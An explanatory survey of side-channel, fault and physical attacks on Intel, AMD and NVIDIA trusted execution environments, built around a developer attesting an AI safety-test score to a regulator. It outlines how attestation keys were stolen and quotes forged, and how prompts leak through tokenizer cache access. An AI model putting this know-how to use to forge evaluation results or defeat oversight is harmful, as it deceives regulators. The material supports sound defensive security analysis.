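# Physical and side-channel attacks on CPU and GPU trusted execution environments

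## What an enclave protects and what its attestation says

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and its administrator. The processor also signs a statement of what software started inside the isolated area. Companies use TEEs mostly in the public cloud, to process sensitive data on servers they don't own. Some blockchain projects use them to accept servers from unvetted operators, and researchers have begun to propose using them to show outsiders how an AI model was run.

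Suppose a developer wants to show a regulator that its new model passes a safety test, but will not hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The regulator will not take the developer's word for the score, so the developer loads the model, the test questions and the scoring program into a TEE on its own server, runs the test there, and publishes the score with a signed statement from the processor. The regulator or anyone else can check the signature without seeing the weights.

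*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls this property computational integrity, in which a certificate shows that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for scoring grant applications. The paper points out that the arrangement can show that the declared model processed the unmodified input under the declared rubric, but not that the model judged well. The developer's signed result has the same limit, since it can be authentic even if the safety questions were too easy.

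### The threat model

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) can read and change everything in the memory of the machines it hosts, and so can anyone with administrator rights over it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a hostile hypervisor can also rewrite the tables that map a guest's addresses to physical memory, inject interrupts, pause and snapshot the guest, and control every device it presents to the guest. TEE designers assume that the hypervisor does all of this with bad intent. AMD's design still offers confidentiality, because the memory controller encrypts the guest's data before it leaves the chip, and integrity, because the hardware detects the hypervisor's tampering with guest memory. It does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the power switch can turn the machine off.

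The verifier, the remote party that relies on the signed statement, still has to trust several things. According to Asad and colleagues, these include the chip maker's manufacturing, its handling of its root keys, its firmware, the cryptography, and the program inside the TEE, which may have bugs of its own. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for the guarantee to hold.

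The verifier also has to trust whoever physically holds the machine, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs defend against (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). The company that runs a cloud's hypervisor usually owns the building too, so a customer who uses a TEE to avoid trusting the company's software still has to trust it with the hardware. That may be reasonable with a large cloud provider that has a reputation to lose. It is much riskier in the developer's case, because the developer has a motive to inflate the score and keeps the server in its own racks. The regulator can't tell the two situations apart from the signed statement, which contains no evidence of where the processor is, as the blockchain research company Flashbots observes.

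The main TEE products differ in what they isolate. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, using a software module that runs in a special processor mode between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) also protects a whole virtual machine, and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the same chip, manages the keys. Virtual machines protected by either technology are called confidential VMs.

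NVIDIA has extended TEEs to GPUs. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the H100 was the first AI accelerator with comprehensive confidential-computing features, which NVIDIA's software has supported since July 2023. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and exchanges encrypted data with a confidential VM on the CPU, so it always needs an Intel or AMD TEE as well. Because large models run on GPUs, the developer's safety test would normally depend on both chips.

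### Measuring the software

Attestation begins when the host loads the software. On AMD machines the host hands the initial memory of the confidential VM to the Secure Processor one page at a time, and the Secure Processor keeps a running hash. A hash function such as SHA-384 turns data of any length into a short fingerprint (48 bytes in this case), and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In simplified form, each page updates the running value like this:

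new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

The measurement is the value computed after the last page. Each value depends on the previous one, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the measurement.

Intel TDX splits the work. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes one register that covers the virtual firmware with which the machine starts, and four more for software that loads later. These four start at zero, and the software inside can only extend them:

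register = SHA-384(register, new value)

A program that starts late can add to the record in Intel TDX's four runtime measurement registers, but it cannot remove what earlier software put there. By convention, the first register holds measurements of configuration data, the second of the operating system kernel and its boot settings, and the third of the applications. The fourth is reserved.

On SEV-SNP, according to Asad and colleagues, the measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system in memory, the kernel's command line and the starting state of the processor. It does not cover code that the machine downloads or files that it reads from disk after boot, such as the weights of a large model. Unless the measured software itself hashes the weights and records or checks the result, the developer could swap one model for another without changing the measurement.

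### Forming and signing the report

Software inside the TEE can now request an attestation report, the signed statement that contains the measurement. On both Intel and AMD, the software can include 64 bytes of its own data in the request, and the processor signs them as part of the report. If the regulator sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and finds it in the report, it knows the report is new. The software can also include the hash of a public key, so that the regulator knows its encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. Without this link between the key and the report, a compromised machine could forward the regulator's request to an uncompromised one and pass back the answer.

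The software can also include a statement of any length by hashing it and supplying the hash. For the safety test, the document would list the hash of the weights, the hash of the question set and the score. The processor signs whatever 64 bytes it receives without checking what they represent, so the score is only as reliable as the program that computed it, and the regulator has to identify that program by its measurement.

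AMD's Secure Processor signs the report directly, while Intel uses two steps. The CPU first produces a local report and authenticates it with a key that never leaves the chip, so only that machine can verify it. Intel's Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave, then checks the report and signs it with an attestation key, producing a "quote" that outsiders can verify. TDX uses the same process, so the signature on a confidential VM's quote depends on the security of an SGX enclave on the same machine.

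### The key chains

A regulator has never seen the key that signed the developer's report, so the regulator needs evidence that the key belongs to a real TEE. Each chip maker provides this evidence through a chain of certificates, in which each key signs a statement about the next.

On Intel machines, the Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, confirms that the signing request came from a legitimate Quoting Enclave and signs the key with the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel issues a certificate for the PCK that chains up to the SGX Root CA. Fortanix, a security company, points out that this root, despite its name, also serves TDX.

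AMD's chain starts with the AMD Root Key (ARK), which signs an intermediate key for each processor family (ASK). The ASK signs a certificate for the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and the VCEK signs reports. The chip derives its VCEK from its firmware version numbers and secrets in its fuses, so each chip has a different key for each firmware version. A cloud provider that doesn't want to reveal which chip it is using can load an alternative key from AMD, the VLEK, whose certificate omits the chip's identity.

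NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 and certifies the matching public key through its own certificate authority. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and the verifier compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes alongside its driver and firmware releases.

The developer's test therefore yields two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU, and the verifier needs to know that the two chips worked together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which the software inside the confidential VM fetches the NVIDIA report and places it in the user-data field of the TDX quote, so that Intel's signature covers both. This works if the software fetched the report from its own GPU, and the verifier's only evidence of that is the CPU's quote. Once Chuang and colleagues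 could forge Intel quotes, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

### What the verifier checks

With the report and certificates in hand, the regulator should, in roughly this order:

- follow the certificates up to the chip maker's root key, using its own stored copy of that root, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one
- check that the maker has not revoked any certificate in the chain
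- verify the signature on the report
- check that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off
- compare the measurement with the one it expects
- compare the supplied data with its nonce and with the hash of the published result.

A valid signature shows that an attestation report came from genuine hardware. An attacker can buy genuine hardware and run anything on it, so a verifier who checks only the signature learns very little.

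The expected measurement is the hardest item to obtain. The regulator has to build the same software from source and get the same bytes, and Asad and colleagues warn that one timestamp inside a binary is enough to prevent a match. If the developer keeps its testing program secret, the regulator can confirm that a particular program ran, but not what it does. The measurement also describes the software only as it was loaded, so it would not change if an attacker later broke into the confidential VM through an ordinary bug.

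In its security review of TDX 1.5, Google says customers may delegate verification to a service but must take responsibility for the decision. Much of that decision concerns old firmware.

### Updates and revocation

Chip makers expect to find flaws in their TEEs and have built in a way to recover from many of them. Intel calls this process TCB recovery. Intel releases corrected firmware, raises its security version number, and publishes signed data on which versions are current. A verifier compares a quote with these data and gets a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". Intermediate statuses cover machines that have the latest patches but still need a settings or software change.

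In practice, old versions stay acceptable for months. Cloud providers need time to patch their fleets, and Intel says in its attestation documentation that verifiers may have to accept an out-of-date machine within limits; one of its sample policies allows seven months. The default delay is longer. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers can request new verification data from the day of disclosure, but otherwise receive them twelve months later. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on February 10, 2026, and the matching data become the default on February 10, 2027. Until then, a regulator who keeps the default settings may see "UpToDate" for a machine without those fixes. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, Intel's verification data no longer give that processor a positive result.

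AMD ties the signing key, called the VCEK, to the firmware version. After an update the chip can derive a new VCEK, and the derivation is one-way, so someone who stole the old key cannot compute the new one. Verifiers can then reject reports from firmware below a minimum version. The scheme fails if an attacker obtains the secret from which the chip derives all its VCEKs, which researchers have extracted from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

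Neither mechanism helps against an attack that the maker cannot or will not fix. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate". The status was correct by Intel's definition, because the machine had every available patch.

When a key is stolen, the chip maker can revoke it by publishing a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. The *TEE.fail* researchers ran a bot that issued fake quotes with a genuine Intel key, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. Intel also warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and would keep accepting the fakes. Any verifier with an outdated copy has the same problem. A larger problem is that Intel can revoke only the keys it knows were stolen, and a thief who uses a key sparingly gives Intel no reason to suspect a theft.

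### Leaks, alterations and stolen keys

Attacks on TEEs do damage of three kinds, which have very different consequences for someone reading a signed safety result.

The most common failure is a leak, in which the attacker reads data inside the TEE. In the developer's case, a cloud provider might learn the weights, or the developer might learn secret test questions supplied by a third party. A leak alone produces no false report, because the program still runs as measured and the published score is still the one it computed. But if the program signs its results with its own private key and puts only the hash of the public key in the report, anyone who reads the private key can sign any score, and it will match a genuine attestation report. This affects only results signed with that key.

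An attacker can also alter the computation while it runs, or make the processor record a measurement that does not match the software. The resulting report is false about what ran, but the real attestation key signed it on the real machine, so a verifier who follows every step above will accept it. The attack must succeed on the machine that produces the report, so it does not undermine reports from other machines, and the attacker must normally repeat it for each new false result.

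Theft of the attestation key, or of a key above it in the chain, is the worst of the three. It often starts with a leak from the enclave or processor that does the signing. The thief can then forge a report with any measurement and any supplied data, without a TEE. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen PCK to certify attestation keys they had generated, and could then sign arbitrary SGX and TDX reports on any CPU. A forged report can also lead to further leaks, because many systems release decryption keys or confidential data to any machine that passes attestation.

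An attacker needs to steal the attestation key from only one machine to forge quotes. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each Intel platform has its own key, so a theft compromises the identity of a single CPU, but a verifier cannot tell from a quote whether a thief signed it. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor will therefore accept forgeries from anywhere in the world until Intel revokes the key, while one that accepts only a list of known processors will accept them only if the compromised processor is on the list. On AMD, a stolen VCEK lets an attacker forge reports for one chip at one firmware version. The secret from which the VCEK is derived lets the attacker forge them for that chip at every version, including versions it has never run.

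## Attacks on Intel SGX from inside the processor

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its Skylake processors, and researchers published serious new attacks on it every year from 2018 to 2023. An enclave runs on the same cores as the hostile operating system, uses the same caches and internal buffers, and relies on that operating system for memory and processor time. Most of the attacks exploit this sharing. The main attacks described here, except VoltPillager, work entirely in software. The attacker usually needs administrator rights, which the developer in the safety-test example has on its own server.

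According to *SoK* (also known as SGX.Fail), a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, programmers have to prevent leaks through an enclave's pattern of memory use, but only Intel can stop attacks that read an enclave's data directly or disturb its calculations.

### Watching how an enclave uses memory

SGX lets the operating system manage the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory in 4,096-byte blocks called pages. In a controlled-channel attack, a hostile operating system marks one of the enclave's pages as absent. When the enclave next accesses that page, the processor stops it and reports a page fault. The operating system records the page, restores it, marks another page as absent and lets the enclave continue.

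The operating system cannot read the contents of the pages, but it can record the order in which the enclave uses them. If a program runs one function for each 0 in a secret key and another function, on a different page, for each 1, that order reveals the key. Xu, Cui and Peinado, who published the technique in 2015, used it to recover whole text documents and the outlines of JPEG images from programs that used standard software libraries.

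Cache attacks give finer detail. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that the enclave used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues lists what an attacker can learn from each kind of observation:

| What the attacker observes | What it reveals |
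|---|---|
| Page faults, or the "accessed" and "dirty" marks in the page tables | which 4,096-byte page the enclave used |
| Competition for memory-chip rows | which block of 1,024 to 8,192 bytes |
| Caches | which 64-byte line |
| Memory dependencies | which 4-byte word |
| Branch predictors | which way the program branched |
| Interrupt timing | individual instructions |

These measurements are hard to interpret while the enclave runs at full speed. SGX-Step, a tool published in 2017, sets the processor's timer so that an interrupt arrives after the enclave has executed a single instruction. The attacker takes a measurement, resumes the enclave for one more instruction, and repeats. (Researchers later single-stepped TDX and SEV-SNP as well.) The delay before the processor responds to the interrupt also reveals information, because it depends on the instruction that was running. In an attack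 called CopyCat, researchers recovered an ECDSA signing key from one run just by counting the instructions that the enclave executed.

A developer could use a leak of this kind to fake a safety result. If the testing program signs its scores with a private key, and the signing code takes different paths for different keys, the developer could recover the key by single-stepping the program and then sign false scores with it.

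The usual defence is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. Programmers have written constant-time versions of the main cryptographic algorithms, but the approach is hard to extend to other software. Oblivious RAM, which disguises a program's memory accesses, is more general but slow. Intel has also added AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave respond to interrupts with its own code. Van Schaik and colleagues expect it to stop some interrupt-based attacks.

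Intel leaves it to the enclave's programmer to prevent most leaks of this type, so a machine can have a perfect attestation status while running an enclave that leaks its keys through the cache. The regulator would have to read the enclave's source code to discover the leak.

### Foreshadow and the attestation keys

To save time, a processor starts on later instructions before it knows whether it should run them, and discards the results if it should not have. This is called transient execution. Data that the discarded instructions loaded stay in the cache, and an attacker can detect them by timing memory accesses.

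Foreshadow, published in August 2018, used transient execution to read enclave memory. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The attacker gets the processor to bring the enclave's data into the L1 cache, the small, fast memory closest to the core.
2. The attacker marks the enclave's page as absent and tries to read a secret byte from it.
3. The processor will refuse the read, but before it does so, it passes the byte from the L1 cache to the instructions that follow.
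4. Those instructions load one of 256 locations in the attacker's own memory, depending on the value of the byte.
5. The processor cancels the instructions. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the fast one gives the value of the byte.

The attack needs no bug in the enclave's code, and the enclave's programmer can do nothing to prevent it. It works even when the enclave is not running, because SGX allows the operating system to swap enclave pages out to ordinary memory and back in, which brings their contents into the cache. An attacker can also read the enclave's register values, because the processor saves them to memory at every interrupt.

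*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) extracted the attestation keys from Intel's own enclaves and used them to forge attestation responses. According to the paper, the extracted keys affect millions of devices. This is because SGX then used an attestation scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which protects users' privacy with a group signature that shows a quote came from some processor in a large group without showing which. Quotes forged with the key from one laptop therefore could not be told apart from those of the honest machines in its group.

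Intel changed the microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor, to flush the L1 cache whenever an enclave exits. This did not protect machines that use Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs run on one core at the same time, so their owners had to turn Hyper-Threading off. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX* (2025) has recommended turning it off since the January 2023 version.

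The Foreshadow paper states that the attack exploited a bug in Intel's implementation and did not undermine the architecture of SGX. The security vendor Anjuna later quoted this passage to reassure its customers. If that was right, Intel could fix the bug, replace the keys and restore trust.

### SGAxe: the keys leak again

In 2019 researchers disclosed Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS), a group of flaws that exposed data in the small buffers through which a core moves values to and from memory. An attacker could capture only the data that happened to be passing through, so Intel's fix was to clear the buffers when the processor leaves an enclave, again with Hyper-Threading off.

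CacheOut (2020) showed that an attacker could choose which data to leak by forcing it out of the L1 cache, which made the processor move it into a buffer that still leaked. Combining this with page swapping gave attackers much the same power as Foreshadow on machines that already had the fixes for Foreshadow and MDS.

SGAxe, published the same year, used CacheOut to take the attestation key. The Quoting Enclave stored this EPID key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that only the processor could derive for that enclave. SGAxe read the sealing key out of the processor and decrypted the file. An attacker with the attestation key could then sign quotes that Intel's attestation service accepted as genuine.

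Intel had acknowledged the underlying flaw in January 2020 and released a fix about three months later. In June researchers disclosed CrossTalk, which leaks data from a buffer that all the cores share. It let an attacker on a different core steal an enclave's sealing key as the processor derived it, or the random numbers from which the enclave made its signing keys. Turning off Hyper-Threading did not help, so Intel had to restrict the buffer to one core at a time.

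### ÆPIC Leak and Downfall

Intel's Ice Lake and Rocket Lake processors, released between 2019 and 2021, were immune to Foreshadow, MDS and CacheOut, but ÆPIC Leak, disclosed in August 2022, affected both. It is an architectural bug, meaning that the processor returns the secret as the result of an ordinary read. The attacker needs no transient execution or timing measurements, and so has no noise to filter out.

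The bug is in the interrupt controller, whose registers the operating system reads at fixed memory addresses. Each register occupies the first 4 bytes of a 16-byte slot. When a program reads the 12 unused bytes, the affected processors return data left in a queue between two levels of the cache, which can include an enclave's data. The attack therefore recovers 75% of the bytes in a cache line, but only for every other line. The attacker needs administrator rights to reach the controller. The attack extracted AES, RSA and attestation keys from enclaves within a few seconds.

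Downfall, disclosed in August 2023, again used transient execution. It exploits a flaw in the "gather" instruction, which collects values scattered around memory. During transient execution, gather can pass on old contents of the vector registers, left by whatever ran on the core before. Intel's AES instructions keep their keys in these registers. An attacker only needs to run code on the same core as the enclave.

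Downfall affected every SGX processor family in the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, from Skylake in 2015 to Rocket Lake in 2021. Intel released microcode updates for all of them except Skylake, which had reached the end of its service life.

### Lowering the voltage

The attacks described so far read secrets from an enclave, whereas a fault attack makes the enclave calculate wrongly. Operating systems normally lower a processor's voltage to save power, and Intel processors had an interface that let software with administrator rights adjust it. Plundervolt (2019) used that interface to lower the voltage until the processor occasionally produced a wrong result while still running. SGX checks whether an enclave's data in memory has been altered, but not whether the processor has calculated correctly.

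The team caused faults in three operations: AES encryption, the derivation of enclave keys, and the instruction that creates the local report used to make a quote. To steal an AES key, they encrypted the same data with and without a fault near the end of the calculation. Comparing the two outputs rules out most possible keys, and a computer can quickly find the right one among the rest. A second team published a similar attack, V0LTpwn.

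A fault could in principle also change a test score, but a random error is a poor way to do this because the attacker has to hit the right instruction and get a plausible wrong answer. The published attacks mostly used faults to steal keys, which would let the developer forge any output from the enclave.

Intel's late 2019 microcode update let a machine's firmware disable the voltage interface, which is required for a fully trusted attestation status. VoltPillager (2021) showed that an attacker who can open the case can bypass this fix. The processor sends its voltage requests over a small bus to a regulator on the motherboard, which accepts any correctly formed command without authenticating its source. VoltPillager used an inexpensive device attached to the bus to send commands directly to the regulator and recovered keys from enclaves on fully patched machines.

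Intel has not issued a fix, because its threat model excludes physical attacks. The same exclusion covers WireTap and Battering RAM, two later attacks that use devices on the memory bus.

Power consumption can also leak secrets without any faults. In 2020 the PLATYPUS team used Intel's built-in power meter to work out which instructions an enclave was executing and to recover AES keys. Intel restricted access to the meter, then issued another fix in 2024 for what it called a derivative of the problem. Researchers have also extracted AES keys from how a processor slows down under load, a leak that Intel considers outside SGX's threat model.

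### How long services trusted vulnerable machines

A patch protects a verifier only once machines have installed it and attestation can distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long this took. On machines that used EPID, the processor derived its attestation keys before the operating system started, so if the operating system loaded new microcode later, the machine's quotes would still show the old version. To regain trusted status, the owner had to install new BIOS firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer.

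The team downloaded every BIOS update it could find from six manufacturers and checked them for the microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws. For the typical manufacturer, half of the affected products had a fix 52 days after public disclosure. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. These figures are optimistic because the team assumed that every patchable product had a patch by the end of the study. They also measure only when a patch became available. Owners had to install it manually, and many probably never did.

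Services that relied on SGX would lose customers if they refused unpatched machines, but accepting those machines would make the services less secure. Two case studies show what happened in practice.

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC, and it used SGX to hide the disc decryption keys from the PC's owner. CyberLink's server sent these keys even to machines whose attestation status was GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, meaning that they had a known, unpatched vulnerability. Researchers used Foreshadow to steal the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake computer. They then wrote their own version of the Quoting Enclave, which ran as an ordinary program and signed any measurement they gave it. The server accepted the forged attestations and sent the keys, which the researchers used to play a disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

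**Anyone with a machine that passes attestation can run a node on the SECRET network.** SECRET is a blockchain that promises to keep its users' transactions private. Every node holds the same 32-byte master secret inside an enclave. The network had a market value of about $150 million in October 2022. Its operators believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the attack's discoverers had not tested it on the kind of server the network's documentation required.

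The team set up a node on a Rocket Lake server that Intel's attestation service still rated TRUSTED. They used a controlled-channel attack to stop the enclave just after it had expanded its AES key into a series of round keys, then used ÆPIC Leak to read fragments of the series. Because each round key can be calculated from its neighbours, they could fill in the missing bytes and recover the original key. They used it to decrypt the master secret, which would have let an attacker read every account balance and transfer in the network's history. The team decrypted only its own transactions.

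SECRET had designed its network so that breaking SGX would not let anyone steal or create money, and that protection held. The operators blocked vulnerable machines and moved to a new master secret, but this did not fully restore privacy, because the old blockchain remains public and anyone who extracted the old master secret can still read it.

The team also extracted the attestation key from the same TRUSTED server. They mention this only briefly, but it is the more important result for a regulator. With that key, a developer could have signed a quote for any safety result, and every check would have succeeded.

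### Does patching answer the attacks?

Intel can fairly reply that it patched the flaws within its threat model and that verifiers can require the patches. Once verifiers do, an attestation key stolen from an unpatched machine should also stop being useful, because the machine gets new keys after the update. On this view, a regulator who accepts only fully patched machines can ignore the past attacks.

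Past attacks do not justify that much confidence in a patched machine. SGAxe worked on machines with all the patches for Foreshadow and MDS, and ÆPIC Leak worked on processors that Intel built after those flaws were known. In both cases, a careful verifier would have seen the best possible status for a machine whose owner could steal its attestation key. A patched machine is safe from the attacks Intel knew about when it wrote the patch, which is useful but a weaker guarantee than most readers of a signed statement would assume.

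Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak and a related group of flaws on August 9, 2022, but planned to change the attestation status of affected EPID machines only by March 7, 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, Intel moved the date up to November 29, 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Until the status changed, a verifier could not conclude from a TRUSTED quote that a machine was protected against these flaws.

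Before ÆPIC Leak was disclosed, a verifier did not know about it. Between the disclosure and the status change, the verifier knew that some processors were vulnerable but could not tell from a TRUSTED status whether a particular machine was one of them. An EPID quote contained a group number that corresponded to the processor type and microcode version, but Intel did not publish the list needed to interpret it, so SECRET needed Intel's help to work out which groups to block.

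After the status change, a verifier could reject new quotes from unpatched machines but could not tell whether old ones were genuine. If a developer had published a safety result from a Rocket Lake server in September 2022, the signature would be valid whether the developer had run the test or had stolen the key and made up the score. To check the result, the regulator would have to have the test rerun on a patched machine.

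Intel has since discontinued the EPID attestation service, which it had scheduled to end on April 2, 2025, leaving the newer scheme in which each machine has its own certified key. Some fixes also no longer need new BIOS firmware. The operating system can load the microcode, shut down all enclaves and run an instruction that updates the security version, after which new quotes show the patch. Intel lists two recent flaws in its third-generation Xeon servers that owners can fix this way, and two that still require a BIOS update.

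The default wait for new verification data is now twelve months, longer than the seven months Intel first planned for ÆPIC Leak. The option to request the data early would have removed most of the wait in 2022 for those who knew about it.

Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, reports that on March 31, 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor after gaining the ability to run his own microcode. Intel cannot replace the key with an update because it is in the chip's fuses. Gemini Lake is a low-power design for cheap computers, and the extraction does not show that the same method works on Xeon servers. However, Intel still lists Gemini Lake as a supported SGX platform, so a verifier that accepts any genuine SGX machine may accept a Gemini Lake machine.

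According to the blog, the attacks on SGX were a predictable result of using it in the wrong place. Intel designed SGX for desktop copy protection, where one user owns the machine, and cloud companies then put it on servers that many customers share. This explains why cache attacks became a more serious concern, but it does not explain the worst failures. Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak all work for an attacker who owns the machine, and PowerDVD used SGX for copy protection, as Intel had intended. A developer who has a safety result to prove also owns the machine and could use the same attacks.

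### The retirement of SGX

Intel had already dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors, starting with the 11th and 12th generations. At that time, Intel described its plans for SGX on Xeon servers as "full steam ahead". On a support page last reviewed in January 2022, Intel told worried customers that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable processors.

On October 9, 2026, Intel announced that it would end SGX on servers too. The upcoming Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon will be the last to include it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, and Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. The company will focus on TDX instead.

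The main reason is convenience, according to Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026). Programmers have to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts to use SGX, but they can run existing software under TDX without major changes. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) treats the decision as an implicit admission that AMD, which protected whole virtual machines from the start, had made the better choice for hosting companies.

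A regulator will have to deal with SGX for some years, because supported machines can keep producing quotes into the 2030s. Moving to TDX also makes the protected software harder for outsiders to review, because a confidential VM contains an entire operating system, while an enclave can be a program small enough to read in full. Antipov warns that organisations which use SGX to check specific software components will need to redesign their protections. On the processors that follow Diamond Rapids, Intel will also have to replace the SGX enclave that signs TDX quotes, and verifiers will have to decide whether to trust the replacement.

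## Side channels against confidential virtual machines

Confidential VMs, like enclaves, are vulnerable to side channels. The hypervisor still schedules the guest, handles its interrupts, assigns its memory and shares the processor's caches with it. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) traces most TEE-specific side channels to the untrusted host's continued control of timers and memory.

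Under TDX, the hypervisor cannot edit the tables that map a guest's memory. It has to request changes through the TDX module, Intel's software layer between the hypervisor and the guest. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that a hostile hypervisor can use these requests to learn the order in which a guest accesses its pages, as in the controlled-channel attacks on SGX. The hypervisor has the module block a range of the guest's memory, then unblocks one page at a time as the guest tries to use it.

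Neither Intel nor AMD promises to prevent this attack. In its threat model for TDX, Intel leaves it to software developers to defend against side channels in shared hardware. In its notice about *TDXRay*, AMD also places such techniques outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. A verifier would not notice the attack, because the attestation report contains no evidence of what the hypervisor is doing.

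### Single-stepping a whole machine

Single-stepping gives the attacker the most detail, as it did with SGX. It is harder against a virtual machine than against an enclave because a virtual machine runs a full operating system that handles interrupts itself. Wilke's group single-stepped virtual machines on SEV-SNP, which had no built-in defence, and released a toolkit called SEV-Step that other researchers have since used.

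Wilke reports that an attacker can exploit LUKS2, the standard disk-encryption format on Linux, to trick the guest into decrypting its disk with a routine that leaks the key through the cache. Having a safer routine installed doesn't protect the guest if the host can influence which one it uses.

Intel's TDX module checks for signs of single-stepping and, when it finds them, switches to a prevention mode in which the guest runs for an unpredictable number of instructions before the hypervisor regains control. In *TDXdown* (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth got around both the detection and the prevention mode. They distorted the module's measure of elapsed time so that it never switched modes, which let them single-step the guest reliably. They filtered out empty steps, in which the timer fired before the guest had executed anything, by monitoring the instruction cache.

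StumbleStepping, the other attack in *TDXdown*, works while prevention mode is on. In this mode the module re-enters the guest once for each instruction, and every re-entry leaves a trace in the cache. The hypervisor can count these traces to learn how many instructions the guest has executed, although it cannot stop the guest after each one. According to the *TDXdown* project page, this count was enough for an end-to-end attack on the cryptographic library wolfSSL. *TDXdown* also extracted a key from OpenSSL.

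Intel responded with version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, which stopped all the single-stepping attacks then known. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new one. It also showed that a hypervisor can use clflush, an instruction that removes a line from the cache, on guest memory that it isn't allowed to read. The time the instruction takes shows whether the guest has recently used that line. This technique recovered an AES key after 8,986 observed encryptions. When it was combined with single-stepping, a single observation was enough to recover the secrets that authenticator apps use to generate TOTP login codes.

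The AES result has limited practical importance because the attack was against a "T-table" implementation, which looks up values at addresses that depend on the key. Modern programs normally use the processor's AES instructions instead. The TOTP result is more worrying because the attack needs only one observation, so it works even on a secret that the guest uses only once.

Google describes Intel's single-stepping countermeasures as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection rather than a guarantee. Rauscher and colleagues concluded that TDX needs more such countermeasures.

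### Counters, bandwidth and power

A hypervisor can also learn something about what a guest is doing from the processor's performance counters, which count events such as cache misses and branches. CounterSEVeillance combined these counters with single-stepping to attack SEV-SNP guests. According to AMD's *SNPeek* notice, which responds to a later toolkit, Zen 5 processors have a feature that addresses leakage through the counters. The notice lists older EPYC series, including the 7003 and 9004, as affected.

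Cloud providers also use hardware controls to divide cache space and memory bandwidth among their customers. Researchers have used these controls as side channels against SEV-SNP. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* again places such attacks outside the threat model. Another attack, PowerHooK, makes the processor speculatively repeat parts of the guest's code until a faint power signal becomes clear enough to reveal bytes of an AES key. AMD says that PowerHooK needs access to the processor's power meter.

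### Constant-time code and language models

Constant-time code protects programs in confidential VMs, as it does in enclaves, against attackers who watch which branches a program takes or which memory it accesses. It would have stopped the attacks on wolfSSL and on the T-table version of AES, and AMD recommends it in its responses to SNPeek and TDXRay. It does not stop attackers who watch how encrypted memory changes, since those changes can still reveal keys.

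The larger difficulty is the amount of software in a virtual machine. Wilke considers it feasible to rewrite a cryptographic library or a small application as constant-time code, though programmers often make mistakes in doing so. Rewriting all the software in a confidential VM is not feasible, and the main attraction of confidential VMs is that customers don't have to rewrite anything.

For example, before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into words and fragments of words and looks up each one in a table. The memory addresses it reads depend on the text. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU.

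Hornetz and colleagues used this to read users' prompts from a TDX guest. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the attacker first sends its own prompts to find out where each table entry is in memory. The layout stays the same until the program restarts, so the attacker has to do this only once. It then records which entries each user's prompt touches, to within a 64-byte cache line.

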